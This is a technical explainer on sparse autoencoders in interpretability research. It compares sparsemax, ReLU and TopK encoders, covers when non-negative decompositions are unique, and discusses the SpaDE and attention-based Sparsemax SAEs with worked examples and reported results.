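Training requires the slopes of this function as well as its values. Martins and Astudillo show that when k entries have nonzero shares, raising the score of one by a small amount ε raises its share by ε(1 − 1/k) and lowers each of the other nonzero shares by ε/k. In the example, raising the first score by 0.1 changes the shares to (0.70, 0.30, 0, 0). A small change to a score below the threshold has no effect, so an atom with a share of zero gets no training signal through its score from that activation, much as with a ReLU whose input is negative.

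### Sparsemax, softmax, ReLU and TopK

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists ReLU, TopK and sparsemax as projections onto different sets. ReLU returns the closest point of the orthant. TopK, if it also discards negative scores, returns the closest non-negative vector with at most k non-zero entries. Applied to the same four scores, they give different codes:

| function | output for (1.2, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5) | what determines the zeros |
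|---|---|---|
| softmax | (0.44, 0.32, 0.16, 0.08) | no zeros |
| ReLU | (1.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0) | the sign of each score |
| TopK with k = 2 | (1.2, 0.9, 0, 0) | rank among the scores |
| sparsemax | (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) | distance below the largest scores |

Adding 0.6 to every score makes the last one positive, so ReLU gives four non-zero coefficients. TopK keeps the same two atoms but increases both coefficients. The outputs of softmax and sparsemax don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Sparsemax acts like a ReLU whose threshold depends on all the scores. Hindupur and colleagues use sparsemax in SAEs, and so does *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It lets the number of active atoms vary from one activation to the next.

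Kyrillidis, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse projections onto the simplex*, combine TopK and sparsemax to find the closest simplex code with at most k non-zero shares. They prove that keeping the k largest scores and projecting those onto the simplex gives this code. Suppose a code gave a share u to an atom with score vⱼ and nothing to an atom with a higher score vᵢ. Moving u to the higher-scoring atom would reduce the squared distance by 2u(vᵢ − vⱼ), so the original code was not the closest.

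Kyrillidis and colleagues apply this projection after each gradient step on the reconstruction error, which extends the method to dictionaries whose atoms overlap. Its guarantees require small groups of atoms to be nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues object that k is usually unknown and that the results are sensitive to setting it too high.

### Scaling the scores

A share cannot exceed one, so τ is at least the largest score minus one. Any atom whose score is at least 1 below the largest therefore gets a share of zero. Multiplying all the scores by a larger positive number s widens the gaps between them, which can set more shares to zero.

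| s | sparsemax | softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.40, 0.34, 0.20, 0.06) | (0.29, 0.27, 0.24, 0.20) |
| 0.5 | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05, 0) | (0.35, 0.30, 0.21, 0.15) |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.32, 0.16, 0.08) |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0) | (0.58, 0.32, 0.08, 0.02) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.76, 0.23, 0.01, 0.0008) |

The gap between the two largest scores is 0.3, so sparsemax uses a single atom once s reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Martins and Astudillo note that softmax approaches the same result only as s grows without limit. Sparsemax uses all the atoms exactly when the scores are so close together that the amounts by which they exceed the lowest one add up to less than 1. In a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, the average excess would have to be below 1/131,072, so completely dense codes should be rare. Codes with thousands of active atoms are still possible if many scores are nearly tied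 at the top.

Scaling can do the same job as a sparsity penalty. If we subtract λ‖p‖² from the sparsemax objective, with λ below 1, we can rearrange it as

‖p − v‖² − λ‖p‖² = (1 − λ) ‖p − v/(1 − λ)‖² + a constant.

The best code is therefore the sparsemax of the scores multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). Li and colleagues derive this result for removing noise from a simplex code. With λ = 0.5, the scores double and the code in the example is (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0). So an encoder that learns the scale of its scores can make its codes sparser without an explicit penalty, but it can also make them denser if that improves the reconstruction.

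## When a decomposition is unique

A decomposition may not be unique, either because one dictionary allows different codes for the same activation or because different dictionaries fit the same activations. A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its atoms. Non-negativity helps make both codes and dictionaries unique, but most of the guarantees require fewer atoms or much sparser features than is usual for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

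### Codes for a fixed dictionary

When coefficients can have either sign, an activation never has just one exact code in an overcomplete dictionary, but one code may be sparser than all the others. Bruckstein and colleagues define the *spark* of a dictionary as the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If an exact code uses fewer than half that many atoms, every other exact code uses more. The difference between two different exact codes is a combination of atoms that adds up to zero, so together the two codes must have at least as many non-zero coefficients as the spark.

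A non-negative code can satisfy a stronger condition, that no other exact non-negative code exists, sparse or dense. Suppose z uses k atoms and z + v is another exact non-negative code. Then Dv = 0, and v can be negative only where z is positive, so v has at most k negative coefficients. If every non-zero v with Dv = 0 has more than k negative coefficients, z is therefore the only exact non-negative code. Wang and colleagues list this condition as also necessary for every code with up to k atoms to be unique.

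Take the four atoms

d₁ = (1, 0, 1), d₂ = (0, 1, 1), d₃ = (−1, 0, 1), d₄ = (0, −1, 1),

which are the corners of a square raised to height 1. The only combinations that add up to zero are multiples of d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄, with two positive and two negative coefficients. Every code with one atom is therefore unique, but some codes with two atoms are not: (0, 0, 1) is half of d₁ plus half of d₃, and also half of d₂ plus half of d₄. Without the sign constraint even d₁ has a second code, d₂ − d₃ + d₄.

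Checking every such v is impractical for a large dictionary. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* gives a simpler test, in which a non-negative code is the only one if two conditions hold. The first, from the discussion of fixed totals, is that some vector w has a positive inner product with every atom. The second is that the code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/σ) non-zero coefficients. Here σ is the largest value of |uᵢ·uⱼ|/‖uᵢ‖² over all pairs of different atoms, where uᵢ is the atom dᵢ divided by w·dᵢ. For the raised square, w = (0, 0, 1) gives σ = ½ and a bound of 1.5, so the test correctly shows that codes with one atom are unique.

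*Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2013) states a less restrictive bound that replaces σ with the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. The atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707) are a counterexample. Their coherence is 0.707, so the bound is 1.21 and the code that uses only c should be unique. But c is also 0.707a + 0.707b. The proof incorrectly assumes that rescaling the atoms cannot change which of them form faces of a polytope. In this example, dividing c by w·c = 1.41 moves it onto the line segment between a and b. The original test gives σ = 1 here, so it does not guarantee uniqueness.

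### When no code is the only one

If no suitable w exists, as is probably the case for most SAEs, no non-negative code is unique, however sparse it is. Choosing a code then requires another criterion, such as the smallest sum of coefficients. Donoho and Tanner showed in 2005 that if the convex hull of the atoms contains the origin, minimising this sum recovers every non-negative code with up to k atoms if and only if every set of k atoms forms a face of the hull. If the hull does not contain the origin, the same condition applies to the convex hull of the atoms and the origin together.

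In the running example, the hull of the origin, a, c and b is a four-sided figure. The segment from a to c is one of its sides, and the segment from a to b is a diagonal. This is why the code for (2, 1) with the smallest total is (1, 0, 1.41) rather than (2, 1, 0).

In *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, Donoho and Tanner (2008) calculate the probability that a non-negative code is unique when the atoms point in random directions. For m atoms, d dimensions and k non-zero coefficients, it equals the chance of at least m − d heads in m − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For three atoms in a plane and k = 1, this is the chance of a head in a single toss, or ½. In high dimensions, the probability drops abruptly from almost one to almost zero as k rises past 2d − m. With 4,096 dimensions and 6,144 atoms, codes with well under 2,048 non-zero coefficients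 are usually unique. If the number of atoms exceeds 8,192 in the same space, practically no codes are unique.

Atoms with a positive average entry allow unique codes with many more non-zero coefficients. Wang and colleagues consider atoms whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, plus one entry that is always 1. For any fixed ratio of dimensions to atoms, the number of non-zero coefficients that a unique code can have grows in proportion to the number of atoms. But an overcomplete dictionary needs at least 2k + 1 dimensions to make every k-atom code unique, so k cannot exceed 2,047 when d = 4,096.

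### Codes on the simplex

Simplex codes are unique if the atoms are affinely independent. Otherwise, there is a non-zero vector v whose coefficients sum to zero and for which Dv = 0. Adding a small multiple of v to any code whose shares are all positive gives another simplex code for the same activation.

The flat square with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) has v = (1, −1, 1, −1). Its centre is again an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners. A point on one side still has only one code, because any weight on the other two corners would move the mixture off that side. Appending a 1 to each corner gives the four atoms of the raised square, so the simplex and orthant constraints give the same result here.

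### Dictionaries that fit the same data

Even if every code is unique once the dictionary is fixed, many dictionaries may fit the data. For any invertible matrix Q,

X = DZ = (DQ)(Q⁻¹Z).

For any invertible matrix Q, the atoms DQ with the codes Q⁻¹Z reconstruct the data as well as D and Z do. Some choices of Q only reorder or rescale the atoms, which is harmless. Requiring non-negative codes rules out every Q for which Q⁻¹Z has a negative entry, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) also requires DQ to be non-negative.

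These restrictions may still allow many decompositions. Suppose the activations lie in a plane at angles from 20° to 70°, and we want two atoms of length 1. Any pair whose cone contains this range works.

| angles of the atoms | code for a unit activation at 20° | code for a unit activation at 45° | allowed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° and 70° | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.55) | NMF, semi-NMF |
| 10° and 80° | (0.92, 0.18) | (0.61, 0.61) | NMF, semi-NMF |
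| 0° and 90° | (0.94, 0.34) | (0.71, 0.71) | NMF, semi-NMF |
| −30° and 120° | (1.97, 1.53) | (1.93, 1.93) | semi-NMF |

The activation at 20° is pure in one row and almost evenly mixed in another. For NMF, this ambiguity would disappear if the data included activations at 0° and 90°. The atoms would have to be at least that far apart to fit the data, and they couldn't be further apart without negative entries. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the atoms, so they could still move further apart. The same ambiguity exists with more than two atoms, though it may not affect all of them. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) examines when the data determine some atoms but not the others.

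### Pure examples

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume *separability*, which Donoho and Stodden introduced to NMF in 2003. It means that for every atom, some data vector has a code in which only that atom's coefficient is non-zero. In hyperspectral imaging, where each pixel records light at many wavelengths, such a vector is a *pure pixel*, which shows a single material.

Pure examples also make the atoms easy to find. One method first rescales the data so that every code sums to one, which puts all the data in the convex hull of the atoms. Barring ties, the longest data vector is then a corner of the hull, because a mixture of atoms cannot be longer than the longest atom in it. The method records this vector as an atom, removes its direction from all the data, and repeats. According to *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020), several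 fast algorithms of this general type provably recover both factors if the atoms are linearly independent.

Topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, use the same assumption with the roles of the factors swapped. An *anchor word* occurs in only one topic. The equivalent in a network would be a neuron that takes part in only one feature. Under superposition, not every feature can have such a neuron, because there are more features than neurons.

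Pure activations are also unlikely. If there are 3,200 independent and equally common features, with an average of 20 active at once (roughly the density in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data), the chance that a given feature occurs alone in a given activation is 0.00625 × 0.99375³¹⁹⁹, or about one in 80 billion. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Real features are not independent, and short or unusual inputs may activate fewer of them, but a researcher would still need a way to recognise the pure cases. Separability is "easily violated in practice" even in ordinary applications of NMF, according to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017).

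### Scattered codes and the smallest simplex

A weaker assumption is enough if the codes spread out far enough. The codes of m atoms are *sufficiently scattered* if their cone contains every vector v with

v₁ + … + vₘ ≥ √(m − 1) ‖v‖,

and if they also meet a technical condition that excludes borderline cases. These vectors form a round cone that fits inside the positive orthant and touches each of its walls. Separability requires the codes to fill the whole orthant, and scattering requires them only to surround the round cone. For two atoms the round cone is the entire quadrant, so the two assumptions coincide. For three atoms, the slice whose entries sum to one is a disc inside a triangle, touching each side at its midpoint.

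An NMF is unique if its codes and the rows of its dictionary are both sufficiently scattered. As *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains, for the codes this means that each wall, where one atom is absent, must contain some codes, but no code has to be at a corner, where only one atom is present. It is much easier to believe that each feature is sometimes absent than that each one sometimes occurs alone.

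Atoms with negative entries cannot meet the requirement on the dictionary. In that case, one can instead find the smallest-volume simplex that encloses the data. Its corners are the true atoms if the atoms are affinely independent and the codes sum to one and are sufficiently scattered.

Six activations in a plane show why scattering matters. Let their codes be the six orderings of (t, 1 − t, 0), where t is more than ½. The activations are then the corners of a hexagon, three of whose sides lie along the sides of the true triangle. Extending the other three gives an upside-down triangle that also encloses the data and has (3t − 1)² times the area of the true triangle.

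| t | relative area of the upside-down triangle | sufficiently scattered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | no |
| 0.667 | 1 | no, borderline |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | yes, and separable |

A minimum-volume method would select a wrong triangle at t = 0.6 but finds the right one at t = 0.7, even though no activation then contains more than 70% of any atom.

Sparse features could meet this condition. If each code splits its weight equally among s of the m atoms, and every combination of s atoms occurs, the codes are sufficiently scattered whenever s is less than half of m. However, real activations contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and checking the condition directly requires knowing the true codes.

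Real activations also have to satisfy the other assumptions. Their codes must sum to a fixed total, or there must be a vector w that can rescale them to do so. Centered activations have no such w. Noise is also a problem, because if even one activation lies outside the true simplex, an exact fit has to expand the simplex or change its shape. In practice, one would allow some reconstruction error and penalise the volume. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies a stronger form of the sufficiently scattered condition for noisy data. Affine independence also limits the dictionary to d + 1 atoms, which small factorizations of a layer could satisfy but an overcomplete dictionary cannot.

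### What sparse autoencoders can recover

The theory of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allows more atoms than dimensions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that each activation is a sum of true feature directions with sparse, non-negative coefficients. They show that even under this assumption, an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the features.

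The matrix Q also gives a small example. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an encoder without a shift computes the code (x₁ + x₂/2, x₁/2 + x₂). This code is non-negative whenever both features have non-negative strengths, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A decoder with atoms (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33) then rebuilds every activation exactly, although neither atom is a feature. Requiring sparse codes would exclude this solution. TopK with k = 1 could not produce it, because even a single feature gives a code with two non-zero entries. With atoms rescaled to length 1, the code for a single feature would have an l1 norm of 2.24, compared with 1 if the atoms were the features. The objective that Tang and colleagues analyse has no l1 penalty, so the result is most relevant to SAEs whose encoders impose little sparsity.

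Training can also stall before it reaches the lowest error. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features, one active at a time, and two atoms. The first atom is (½, ½) and has a coefficient of 1 for either feature, while the second atom is dead. Each feature is off by (½, −½) or its opposite, so the squared errors add up to 1. The average of the two features is the best atom for these coefficients, and 1 is the best coefficient for this atom, so changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. The dead atom receives no gradient. Tang and colleagues call such a point a *spurious partial minimum*. They prove that one exists for every way of dividing the features into groups, with one atom per group and at least two features in some group, provided an encoder can produce that pattern.

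This does not prove that training usually ends at such points. A partial minimum need not be a minimum when the encoder and decoder change together, as they do in gradient descent. In the example, changing both can turn the atom into either of the true features, but the error remains 1 because the other feature is lost. Reducing the error requires reviving the dead atom. On Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues reached a lower final loss by reinitialising dead atoms during training. This fits the account, though having more live atoms should lower the loss anyway.

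The proofs also replace the real loss with one that treats each feature as always occurring alone. For n features, each absent with probability S, the resulting error is at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. The artificial benchmark in the same work has 1,000 features, each absent 99% of the time, which gives a bound of 100C. This is larger than the loss can be, so the theory is not informative about that benchmark.

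The results there depended strongly on the encoder. With 768 dimensions and 16,000 atoms, TopK matched 84.9% of the true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU matched none, and their average best similarities were 0.21 and 0.24. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which compares the true directions with the encoder's weights. It may be useful for these weights to point away from a feature if that reduces interference from others. Tang and colleagues tied some atoms to known features, which raised TopK's score on the remaining features to 87.6%. This *feature anchoring* reduces the ambiguity directly, but it requires knowing some features in advance.

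Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a closed-form solution for SAEs and conclude that they generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. They attribute this to training SAEs to reconstruct the observed activations, in which features are already mixed. The best reconstruction need not separate them. They propose reweighting the reconstruction loss to emphasise the features more. Good weights are hard to choose without knowing the features, so they also propose a theoretical rule for choosing them.

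### Incoherent atoms

Recovery is easier if the atoms are *incoherent*, meaning they overlap little. For signed codes, the sparsest code is unique if it uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. This bound is too strict to be useful for SAEs. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.033, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most 15 active atoms. Nelson and colleagues used dictionaries of this size with 40 active atoms.

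They start from a less demanding condition, *restricted isometry*, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Sparse codes and their reconstructions then have similar lengths, so two clearly different codes cannot have almost the same reconstruction. If z and z′ both rebuild x to within a distance η, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2η, and z − z′ has length at most 2η/√(1 − δ).

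Checking every possible set of atoms is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for sets of atoms active in either of two activations drawn from the data. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this version and have low reconstruction error have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The active sets must also vary enough. For example, if two atoms always occurred together, one could mix them without changing the active sets.

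One measure of incoherence takes a set of 80 atoms likely to interact, sums each atom's squared cosine similarities with the other 79, and averages these sums. The result for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M was 0.183. Random directions would give 79/768, or about 0.10, so the trained atoms overlap somewhat more than random ones. Penalizing this quantity in a signed SAE lowered it to 0.114.

An average of this kind can miss the most important failures. Two identical atoms would add only 2/80 = 0.025 to the average, yet one could shift weight freely between them. δ would then be at least 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that training runs agree, not that they find the true features.

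### Unique atoms that the model does not use

All of these conditions concern only the activations, so a decomposition can be unique even when the next layer responds identically to its atoms. For example, suppose the activations have two non-negative entries and include some at 0° and some at 90°. The only NMF with two atoms then has atoms a and b at those angles. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two entries, it responds to one unit of a exactly as it responds to one unit of b.

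Uniqueness also depends on the chosen constraints. Principal component analysis determines its directions up to sign whenever the variances along them differ, yet its atoms for photographs of faces looked very different from NMF's. Both decompositions can be unique for the same data, but at most one can match the features that a model uses. Deciding between them requires an experiment on the model, such as changing an atom's coefficient and observing the effect on later layers.

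## Sparse autoencoders as projections onto a constraint set

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a score for every atom and then turns the scores into coefficients. SAEs differ mainly in the function used for this second step. Hindupur and colleagues treat the function as a projection that moves the vector of scores to the nearest point of a fixed set. The set determines which coefficients are possible and shapes the region of activation space in which each atom is active. An atom can stand for a single concept only if that concept fits a region of this shape, so two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can represent different concepts.

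### From scores to codes

Let Eᵢ be row i of the encoder matrix and eᵢ the shift for atom i. The scores are vᵢ = Eᵢ·(x − b) + eᵢ, and the code is the solution of

minimise ‖z − v‖² subject to z lying in the set S.

As noted earlier, S is the positive orthant for ReLU and, for TopK, the part of it with at most k non-zero coefficients. JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold θ and replaces the rest with zero. Hindupur and colleagues write it as

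ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ),

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. With θ = 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and a score of 0.4 becomes 0. The step function H is a projection too, since it moves v + ½ to the nearest corner of a hypercube, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. But JumpReLU as a whole is not one. Its possible outputs are 0 and everything above 0.5, and a projection would move 0.4 up to 0.5 instead of down to 0.

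Training an SAE therefore nests one problem, the projection that computes each activation's code, inside another, dictionary learning. The projection returns the code closest to the scores, which need not be the code that best reconstructs the activation, as the earlier example of double counting showed. Training can improve the encoder vectors, but the code still comes from this one-step formula.

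### Where an atom is active

An atom's *receptive field*, a term Hindupur and colleagues borrow from neuroscience, is the set of activations for which the atom has a positive coefficient. With ReLU, the receptive field of atom i is the half-space where Eᵢ·(x − b) + eᵢ > 0, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU also gives a half-space, with the boundary shifted.

With TopK, an atom's activity depends on the other atoms. If there are no shifts, atom i scores higher than atom j wherever (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)·(x − b) > 0, and the boundary where their scores are equal passes through b. For a particular set of k atoms out of m to be active, k(m − k) such inequalities must hold. Together they define a *hyperpyramid*, a flat-sided region that widens without end from its tip at b. An atom's receptive field is the union of the hyperpyramids for all the active sets that include it.

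Suppose the encoder vectors equal the earlier atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), with no offset or shifts. TopK with k = 1 activates c for directions between 22.5° and 67.5°, where c scores higher than a and b. ReLU activates c from −45° to 135°. Moving an activation straight away from the origin multiplies all its TopK scores by the same number, so the same atoms stay active. TopK without shifts can therefore separate concepts by direction but not by magnitude.

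A single ReLU or JumpReLU atom can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK atom can do so only if the concept has its own range of directions. Because TopK uses the same number of atoms, k, for every activation, it also suits concepts that all vary in about the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues give reasons to doubt that real concepts meet these conditions. Some networks store information in the magnitude of an activation, in onion-like layers. The days of the week form a circle in two dimensions, while the truth of a statement may need only one dimension. However, these limits apply to single atoms. Several half-spaces can overlap in a small region that none of them isolates, so a ReLU code may contain a concept that inspecting one atom at a time would miss.

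### SpaDE, step by step

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to allow more flexible regions and a variable number of active atoms. Each atom has a *prototype* qᵢ, a learned point in activation space. The autoencoder works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance ‖x − qᵢ‖² from the activation to every prototype.
2. Multiply the squared distances by −s, where s > 0 is a learned scale, so that the nearest prototype gets the highest score.
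3. Apply sparsemax to the scores.
4. Rebuild the activation from the resulting shares and a separate decoder dictionary.

Suppose the prototypes are a, b and c, and x = (0.6, 0.5). The squared distances from x to the prototypes are 0.41, 0.61 and 0.05, respectively. Sparsemax gives a positive share to every prototype whose squared distance is below a cutoff, which depends on s and on the distances of the active prototypes.

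| s | cutoff for the squared distance | shares of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | (0.28, 0.08, 0.64) |
| 2 | 0.48 | (0.14, 0, 0.86) |
| 4 | 0.30 | (0, 0, 1) |

These shares describe how close x is to each prototype, and they differ from the barycentric coordinates of x, which are (0.43, 0.33, 0.24). If the decoder's atoms were also a, b and c, the shares for s = 1 would give the reconstruction (0.73, 0.53). Training has to arrange the prototypes and atoms so that shares based on closeness give a good reconstruction.

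The encoder's code is also the simplex code that minimises

Σ zᵢ‖x − qᵢ‖² + ‖z‖²/(2s).

The first term alone would put all the weight on the nearest prototype. The second rewards spreading it, and matters less as s grows.

Squared distances look like a large departure from ordinary scores, but Hindupur and colleagues show that SpaDE is piecewise linear. Expanding the score gives

−s‖x − qᵢ‖² = 2s qᵢ·x − s‖qᵢ‖² − s‖x‖².

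The last term is the same for every atom, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of sparsemax. This leaves a linear score with encoder vector 2s qᵢ and shift −s‖qᵢ‖². Scoring by distance is therefore equivalent to using a linear encoder in which the length of each encoder vector determines its shift. Sparsemax is the bigger change because it makes each atom's threshold depend on the other atoms' scores.

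In SpaDE, the region where an atom is active is a union of flat-sided pieces around its prototype. This region can be small and bounded if other prototypes surround the atom's own. Regions at the edge of the data extend to infinity, because every activation has at least one active atom, however far it is from the prototypes.

### The distance-weighted penalty

An l1 penalty has no effect on the simplex, as noted earlier, so SpaDE uses

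Σ zᵢ‖x − qᵢ‖².

The distance-weighted penalty comes from *K-Deep Simplex* (2020), which learns local dictionaries and represents each data point with simplex weights. The penalty multiplies each atom's weight by its squared distance from the data point and sums the results. Suppose four atoms sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the activation is 1.5. An equal mixture of the atoms at 1 and 2 reconstructs it exactly, as does an equal mixture of the atoms at 0 and 3. Both codes have an l0 count of 2 and an l1 norm of 1. The penalty is 0.25 for the first code and 2.25 for the second, so minimizing it selects the code that uses the nearer atoms.

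In a plane, the exact code with the lowest penalty uses atoms that form a triangle around x, with no other atom inside the triangle's circumscribed circle. Codes can still tie. For example, if x is at the centre of a square of atoms, all four corners are equally far away, so using the two atoms on either diagonal gives the same penalty.

During training, the penalty also pulls each prototype towards the activations that use it. If it is too strong, each activation ends up using only its nearest prototype, and the method turns into clustering. In SpaDE the penalty acts on the prototypes, not on the decoder's atoms, which can move away from the data. (Archetypal SAEs constrain the atoms themselves.)

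### Clusters with known structure

In the first of four experiments, Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. All four SAEs had 128 atoms. The data were six round clusters in a plane, each representing a concept. The cluster centres were 60° apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from it. The researchers measured how well an atom matched a cluster by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of the atom's active points that belong to the cluster, and the recall R is the share of the cluster's points on which the atom is active.

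The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but at most about 0.5 on an inner cluster. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it must also contain at least one outer cluster, which caps the F1 at about 0.67. If the half-plane contains two extra clusters, the F1 is 0.5. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster.

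TopK did only moderately well on both. This may be because k ranged from 4 to 64, which let TopK activate many more atoms than the two-dimensional data required. Its geometry is unlikely to be the reason, since each cluster has its own 60° sector. With dense codes, TopK reached a lower error than the other three SAEs by using two atoms as ordinary coordinate axes. Otherwise, the four SAEs had similar errors. In a companion post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs.

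The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and about the same total variance. Each SAE had 512 atoms. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, the smallest tested k that worked was 8. The other SAEs used more atoms for higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting SpaDE's number of active atoms almost matched the dimension of each cluster. Unlike SpaDE, ReLU and JumpReLU had atoms that were active across several clusters when their codes were dense.

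This is a good argument against a fixed k, but not for the simplex in particular, because ReLU and JumpReLU adapted too. Another option is BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of activations, so the number kept can vary from one activation to the next. Hindupur and colleagues did not test it.

### A small language model and an image model

For the third experiment, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, then trained SAEs with 256 atoms on its 128-dimensional activations. The concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best atoms had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their best sparsity level was different for each part of speech. The researchers reused SpaDE's settings from the cluster experiments but reported the other SAEs' best results from a range of settings, so SpaDE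 had no tuning advantage.

The fourth experiment used the image model DINOv2 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with about 1,500 images each. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for every class, and they reached 1 for the tench (a fish), the English springer (a dog), the French horn and the petrol pump. An atom with an F1 of 1 for a class must be active on every activation labelled with that class, so it cannot represent only one part of the object. Other SpaDE atoms did respond to parts, such as a dog's ears, paws or snout. Each SAE had 200 atoms for activations of 768 entries, so the experiment did not test overcomplete dictionaries.

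In all four experiments, each activation belonged to exactly one concept. Hindupur and colleagues list this focus on mutually exclusive concepts as a limitation. SpaDE was built to find compact, separate and exclusive groups, so its high scores show that matching the encoder to the data can help, but they don't establish that features in large language models have this structure. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE left much more variance unexplained than SAEs with ordinary non-negative codes.

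Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can produce overspecialised atoms if its codes are too sparse. Each prototype then covers only a small part of a concept, so its atom has high precision but low recall. In the plane experiment, they grouped points with similar SpaDE codes and found that one of the six clusters was split in two.

### Attention over the dictionary

Wang and colleagues reach the simplex by a different route. Their Sparsemax SAE borrows the attention mechanism of a transformer, in which a *query* vector looks for matching *keys* and collects the associated *values*. The activation supplies the query, and each learned concept vector cᵢ supplies a key and a value:

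query = W_Q x, keyᵢ = W_K cᵢ, valueᵢ = W_V cᵢ.

The score of atom i is the inner product of the query and keyᵢ, divided by √d. Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the reconstruction is the weighted average of the values, which are therefore the decoder's atoms. Each atom's key and value come from the same concept vector, so the encoder and decoder cannot vary independently, unlike those of an ordinary SAE. Training uses only the reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty or a preset number k of active atoms.

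The scores have no shifts, so doubling an activation doubles every score. As shown earlier, this can reduce the number of active atoms. If two activations point in the same direction, the longer one can therefore get a sparser code even if both contain the same concepts.

Wang and colleagues trained the Sparsemax SAE and several others on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their normalised squared errors on held-out web text were:

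| SAE | 3,072 atoms | 6,144 atoms | 12,288 atoms | 24,576 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Sparsemax | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The Sparsemax SAE has the lowest error at every size, but the errors rise and fall irregularly as the dictionary grows. Doubling its dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 atoms makes its error more than seven times larger, and doubling it again brings the error back down. TopK follows the same pattern. In principle, a larger dictionary should do at least as well as a smaller one, because it can leave the extra atoms unused. The pattern recurs on Wikipedia text, so the test data are probably not responsible. Some difference between the training runs is a more likely cause, so it is risky to attribute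 the gaps between methods to the methods themselves.

The comparison does not control for sparsity either. TopK used 32 atoms per activation, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the Sparsemax SAE on text. If it used more, we would expect a lower error. They report that on ImageNet the Sparsemax SAE used 24 atoms on average and left 12.9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 16.9% for TopK and 9.8% for ReLU.

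Another experiment separated the effect of sparsemax from that of attention. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only the ten atoms most often active for each ImageNet class. They measured how often CLIP still classified the images correctly.

| encoder | ReLU | sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 22.2% | 39.7% |
| attention | 24.1% | 42.1% |

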